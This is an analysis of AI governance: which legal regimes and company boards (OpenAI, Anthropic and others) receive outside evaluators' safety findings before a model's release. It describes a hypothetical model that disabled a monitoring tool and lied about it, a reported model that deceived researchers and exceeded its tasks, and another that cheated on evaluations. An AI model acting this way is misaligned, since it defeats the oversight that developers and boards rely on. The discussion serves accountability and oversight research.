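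It is not known whether the FTC specifically asked for evaluators' reports. A request for documents on safeguards would cover a report that a model's safeguards had failed, and that report would matter to the investigation if the company had advertised the safeguards as strong. The FTC also planned to send demands to "third party AI organizations", a phrase that could include evaluators. The law lets the FTC send demands to anyone who may hold relevant documents, so an evaluator could have to produce drafts and transcripts it never sent to the developer.

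These powers provide only limited safety information. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and it learns about a finding only if it asks. The records it obtains are exempt from disclosure under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency sues or settles.

In October, the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, also issued a broader, industry-wide mandate to notify and remediate immediately when incidents occur. Curi did not identify a statute behind the mandate or the office that companies must notify.

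### One finding, two weeks before release

Suppose a California company with revenue above $500 million plans to release a model on March 15, 2027. The model exceeds both computing thresholds, and the company has signed the EU code. On March 1, an outside evaluator tells the company's safety team that, in a test for such behavior, the model switched off a monitoring tool and lied about it. Nobody was harmed. The evaluator has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

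The safety team knows because the evaluator agreed to tell it. The legal duties to tell anyone else are as follows:

| Regime | Who must learn of the finding, and when | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI Office, if it requests the documentation | No recipient prescribed |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, in the Model Report by March 15, or by early April if the office accepts a delay | A committee or independent body oversees risk procedures, but no rule sends it this finding |
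| SB 53 | The public, on release, but only through summaries of risk assessments and evaluators' involvement | Only if an employee reports it through the internal channel |
| RAISE Act | The public, on the same terms as in California | No recipient prescribed |
| FTC | FTC, if it demands records that include the finding | No recipient prescribed |

None of these laws requires the company to tell an authority or the public about the finding before release day. New York's and California's incident rules do not apply because the test was meant to provoke the deception. New York's definition of a critical safety incident covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" (quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), and California uses the same wording.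 The EU code's deadlines apply to events that cause serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach, and this test caused neither.

The code would still affect the release decision, because the company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's input informed that judgment. Executives who had never seen the evaluator's finding would have trouble explaining this, but the code does not specify who must show it to them.

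In California, a worried employee could use the internal channel on March 2. If the company had already sent directors its first-quarter report in January, it could wait until the end of June to send the next one, more than three months after the launch.

The duties would change if the model had deceived the company during ordinary work, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. That would be a critical safety incident in both states. If the company discovered it on March 1, it would have to notify New York's office by March 4, in time for officials to ask questions before the launch. It would have until March 16, the day after the launch, to notify California.

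## Whether directors see the results

No law would have required the company in that example to show its board the evaluator's finding before the launch. What directors see therefore depends mostly on each company's rules and on what executives choose to pass on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules about what their directors receive, but there is much less evidence that any particular outside report reached a director.

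### Five degrees of board receipt

Board receipt of test results can mean anything from a letter addressed to the directors to a report they could have found online. The table lists five degrees of receipt, starting with the one that gives management the least room to filter the findings.

| Degree | What directors get | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | Findings that the evaluator sends to the board or a committee itself | A dated message from the evaluator, or a director's acknowledgment |
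| Full report from management | The evaluator's complete text, which executives forward | Board papers with the report attached, or a statement identifying the report and version |
| Management summary | Executives' own account of the findings, written or spoken | Slides or minutes showing that the briefing covered this evaluator's work |
| Access on request | Nothing until a director asks | A rule giving directors the right, plus a request and a reply to show that someone used it |
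| Public material only | The system card and whatever the evaluator publishes | Complete board records with no sign of any other delivery |

A management summary could be ten pages that quote the evaluator's objections in full, or one line on a slide saying that outside testing found no blocking issues. Access on request is weaker than it looks, because a director is unlikely to ask for a report that nobody has mentioned. Outsiders have the most difficulty establishing that directors had only public material. Board papers are private, so a lack of evidence that directors received anything more doesn't show that they didn't.

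The timing of a report to directors matters as much as its form. A one-page summary the day before a launch can affect the decision to launch, but the complete report two weeks later comes too late.

A company's policy can show that executives must brief the board. To confirm that they did, and what they covered, outsiders need minutes, board papers, testimony or a statement that identifies the report. Companies rarely publish such evidence voluntarily, but lawsuits sometimes make it public, as one has for OpenAI.

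### OpenAI's rules

Three boards at OpenAI could receive an evaluator's findings. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, each have their own board. A subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for the company's compliance with the EU code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

The most likely recipient of the results is the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as a committee of its own board. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024 and made it independent of management that September, under Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. OpenAI announced that the committee "will be briefed by company leadership on safety evaluations for major model releases". Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.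 OpenAI (2025) described the same power in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

The 2024 announcement commits OpenAI's leadership to briefing directors on "safety evaluations" for major releases, so directors are promised only management's summary. The term could include outside tests, but the commitment doesn't mention them separately. It also doesn't define a major release or set a deadline, so a briefing the day before a launch would satisfy it.

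Since OpenAI restructured in 2025, Kolter has sat on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board gets about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). He can therefore see the same safety information as the for-profit directors, but not anything management withholds from them. The committee's other three members at the time sat on both boards.

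OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets out how a release decision reaches the committee. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. Leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The framework's governance appendix also lets the board reverse a decision and lets the committee require reports and information from leadership. Directors therefore have access on request, and one who knew that METR had sent OpenAI a report could get the full text. The version with these terms dates from April 15, 2025, when OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

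OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, deals with outside evaluators more directly. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU code. The framework mentions external findings separately, but routes them to a group of OpenAI's own managers, the Safety Advisory Group. Independent evaluators may advise this group on whether a planned release is safe. The committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland receive material changes to the framework itself. As written, the framework gives directors a firmer promise of seeing a new definition of a dangerous model than of seeing an evaluator's opinion that a model meets it.

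Both documents may already be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was replacing the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. The preparedness team, whose staff would pass an evaluator's findings upward, may also be gone. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI responded that it still existed. If the newspaper was right, the people who assessed catastrophic risks together now work in different parts of the company, and evaluators may have lost their usual contacts.

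### What OpenAI's directors are known to have seen

OpenAI has said that its directors examined the safety evidence for at least one model. In the September 2024 announcement, it wrote that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 release. That release was o1-preview, which had come out four days earlier, not the full o1 that the government institutes reported on in December.

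This is better evidence than a policy because it identifies the model and the people who reviewed it. But the company writes the safety assessment itself. METR and Apollo Research had also tested o1-preview, and OpenAI did not make clear whether the directors saw the testers' findings in full, in summary or at all. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the review came before the launch.

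The other evidence is Kolter's trial testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn toward profit. Kolter testified that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for strong nonprofit control of OpenAI. To delay a release, directors must have learned of a safety concern before launch, so the testimony is good evidence that the committee's power is more than a formality. It is much weaker evidence that directors see outside evaluators' results, because the concerns could have come entirely from OpenAI's own tests. Not For Private Gain called the evidence of oversight "limited".

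Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, 2026. He is an AI alignment researcher who once led safety work at US AISI, so he could read an evaluator's report without help. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but did not say which reports the committee receives.

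Christiano is also a senior technical advisor elsewhere, and the OpenAI Foundation noted that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The recusal presumably applies to the advisory role, since he could do little on the committee if it applied there too. Test results should therefore not reach OpenAI's directors informally through him.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

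In September 2026 OpenAI made two decisions about powerful models that should have concerned the committee. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

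This was a major release by any definition, so the 2024 commitment called for leadership to brief the committee. It is unknown whether or when leadership did so, or whether any briefing covered an outside evaluator's findings.

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The launch had been due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account that during internal testing the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI held the model back even though the company had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra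 at working without human help.

It is unclear whether the committee ordered this decision, approved it or heard about it afterward. Under the 2025 framework, management can decline to release a model without the committee's approval. The committee's power matters when management wants to release a model and the directors do not, so the committee may never have used it. Management may also have acted because it expected the committee to object, and that kind of influence leaves no formal record.

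The role of outside evaluators is just as unclear. The reported failures came from internal tests, but METR, Apollo or a government institute could also have found them. OpenAI usually describes outside tests in the system card it publishes at launch, so a model that is never launched may not get one.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published guidelines that could eventually give directors a more useful document to read. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. A committee could ask whether a safety case had dealt with an evaluator's objection, which is easier than searching hundreds of pages of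 test results for the objection. OpenAI was still working on the framework to formalize these practices.

### What Anthropic sends its board

Anthropic sets out what its directors receive in more detail. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. They center on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all its deployed models and some internal ones. A report goes through four steps:

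1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. They collect comments from colleagues and usually also from trusted outsiders.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with "the internal feedback and any available external feedback". They decide whether it is adequate and whether development or deployment plans can proceed.
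4. After approving it, they promptly share "their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's policy lists outside feedback among the materials the two executives receive, but not among those the directors receive. The omission may be accidental, and the policy doesn't forbid the executives from forwarding the feedback. But the policy entitles directors to see objections from Anthropic's employees and not those from outside experts.

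Directors do get some outside results through Risk Reports. A Risk Report must include the evaluations of each model it covers, including those by external parties "as appropriate", along with their results. Because Anthropic's staff write the report, it is a management summary under the five degrees, though an unusually full one that includes the evaluator's numbers.

The board and the trust normally read the report after the decision. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the dangers other developers' models already create, both must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version of the policy, describes the same requirement, so it has been in place since that rewrite.

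The schedule creates a larger gap because Risk Reports do not accompany each new model. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis, but the policy does not require anyone to send it to the board. A model could therefore launch in the second month of a five-month cycle, and the directors might not receive a Risk Report covering it until three months later. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions in the meantime. The directors may well get briefings before every launch, but the policy does not require this.

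Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, and Anthropic must promptly notify the directors if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. An employee who saw a colleague suppress outside results that belonged in a Risk Report could use this channel. The notification requirement would not cover an alarming result that staff handled according to the rules.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

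The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect members of the company's board. It has clearer rights to information about testing than the directors do. Anthropic's policy requires the company to brief the trust regularly on developments related to its Risk Reports, including capability evaluations and safeguards, but has no matching clause for the board.

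Since Version 3.2, which took effect on April 29, 2026, the trust can also require Anthropic to arrange an external review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report. The trust must approve the reviewers, which gives them less reason to please management. The board need only be consulted on the choice.

Without such a request, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to set off a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. GovAI calls this a very high bar.

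When a full review takes place, the reviewer gets a nearly complete copy of the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of getting the copy, so the directors could have the report for about 37 days before they see an independent expert's opinion of it. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

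Reviewers may publish their concerns freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information. Directors therefore see the findings at the same time as everyone else, unless Anthropic or the reviewer shares them earlier. The policy does not specify who would receive a private review, however. The trust would be the obvious recipient because it would have requested the review.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

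Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that also give test results to managers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published theirs in February, and xAI in August. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, review the plan for responding when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under Microsoft's framework, capability assessments go to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who decide whether to deploy the model. The framework also mentions board oversight in general terms. Meta's framework leaves the release decision to company leadership, and xAI's assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers.

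All four texts predate California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so newer versions may differ on who receives the results. The four texts are also a poor guide to what directors receive in practice. The boards of Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta oversee many businesses besides AI, and their directors must divide their time between a model's test results and matters such as advertising, cloud computing and antitrust cases. A finding may need to be more serious to reach those directors than to reach a specialized committee like OpenAI's.

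### From METR's draft to the launch of GPT-5

GPT-5 is a good release to trace because OpenAI's decision process and the date of an evaluator's interim report are both public. METR gave OpenAI the interim report on August 1, 2025, and OpenAI launched the model on August 7, when its April 2025 Preparedness Framework was in force. The table's middle column shows whether OpenAI's published rules provide for each step, and the last column shows whether there is evidence that the step happened.

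| Step | In OpenAI's rules | For GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR sends OpenAI an interim report | Unknown; the contract is private | Documented, August 1 |
| Staff pass METR's findings to the Safety Advisory Group | Inferred from the group's role | Unknown |
| The group recommends safeguards to leadership | Documented | Inferred |
| Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation | Documented | Inferred |
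| Leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee | Documented | Unknown |
| The briefing covers METR's findings | Unknown | Unknown |
| The committee decides whether to use its power to delay | Documented as a power | Unknown |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5, and METR publishes its report | Not applicable | Documented, August 7 |

The evidence is good for the beginning and end of the process but poor for the middle. The two steps marked "inferred" in the last column are fairly safe inferences, because the model launched and OpenAI would have had to break its own rules to launch it without them. The committee's steps are harder to infer, because outsiders would see the same launch whether the directors had considered METR's findings and been satisfied or had never heard of them.

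There were also only three full working days between delivery on Friday, August 1, and launch on Thursday, August 7. A committee of people with other jobs could have read a short summary in that time, but could hardly have questioned METR and asked for more tests. OpenAI may have known some of the results earlier, since METR had been working with the model for weeks.

METR's technical findings on GPT-5 were mostly reassuring, so a brief summary might have been enough for the directors. But METR also remarked that its access had come too late to allow the best response to any significant risk. That remark criticized how OpenAI scheduled outside testing, which directors are best placed to change. Managers preparing a briefing on whether GPT-5 was safe could easily have left it out as irrelevant.

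OpenAI could fill most of the gaps without revealing any test results by publishing the date of the committee's briefing and the names of the evaluators whose findings the briefing covered.

### The case for sending findings to management

Managers can act on a finding, which directors mostly cannot do. When CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If CAISI had written to a board committee instead, someone would have had to forward the message to the engineers, leaving customers exposed for longer.

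Raw results are also easy to misread. For example, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish depended greatly on whether cheating counted as success. A director who saw only the higher figure might demand an unnecessary delay, while one who saw only the lower figure might miss the more important fact that the model cheated so often. The developer's staff can explain such a result and catch errors in it. If every evaluator wrote to the directors separately, the directors could overlook serious warnings among the routine ones.

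Another argument against showing directors the results is accountability. Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If directors started judging test results for themselves, the executives could later blame the board for a bad release. Directors also supervise a decision better when they have not made it. And the government may have classified some findings, which directors without clearances could not see.

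### The case for giving directors the original

The people who summarize an evaluator's report often want to launch the model it criticizes, and their summary can mislead even if they don't lie. For example, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report inaccurately summarized an employee survey on Claude Opus 4.6. A director who had read only Anthropic's report would have had no reason to doubt the summary. METR's correction became public in May, about three months after the model's release.

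*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a harsher example of managers not passing test results to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, tests had repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants and managers knew about it, but the board's minutes didn't show that anyone had told the directors. An honest summary would have been enough to inform them, so the case is stronger support for telling boards about bad results than for sending them the original report.

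Financial auditing goes further. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the outside auditor of a company listed on an American stock exchange has reported directly to a board committee, which also hires the auditor and sets its fee. Congress passed the law after executives at Enron and WorldCom misled investors about the companies' accounts. Auditors still spend most of their time with the finance staff and settle most questions with them, but they report their conclusions and any serious disagreements with management to the committee in their own words.

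The same division of labor would meet most of the objections to involving directors in model testing. Speed and expertise are reasons to send a finding to management first, but they are not reasons to withhold the evaluator's conclusions from the committee. A two-page summary by the evaluator, with management's reply attached, would keep directors from misreading a score and management from softening it. Committees with members like Kolter and Christiano could also understand the full report.

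Unlike financial audits, most model testing is voluntary, so a developer that disliked having an evaluator write to its directors could choose a different evaluator or give this one less access. Evaluators might then write to the board only in emergencies, or tone down their letters. A committee that hired the evaluator itself would remove much of this pressure. Anthropic's trust comes closest to this because it can request a review and approve the reviewer. However, the reviewer would be assessing a periodic Risk Report and might not finish before the next model came out.
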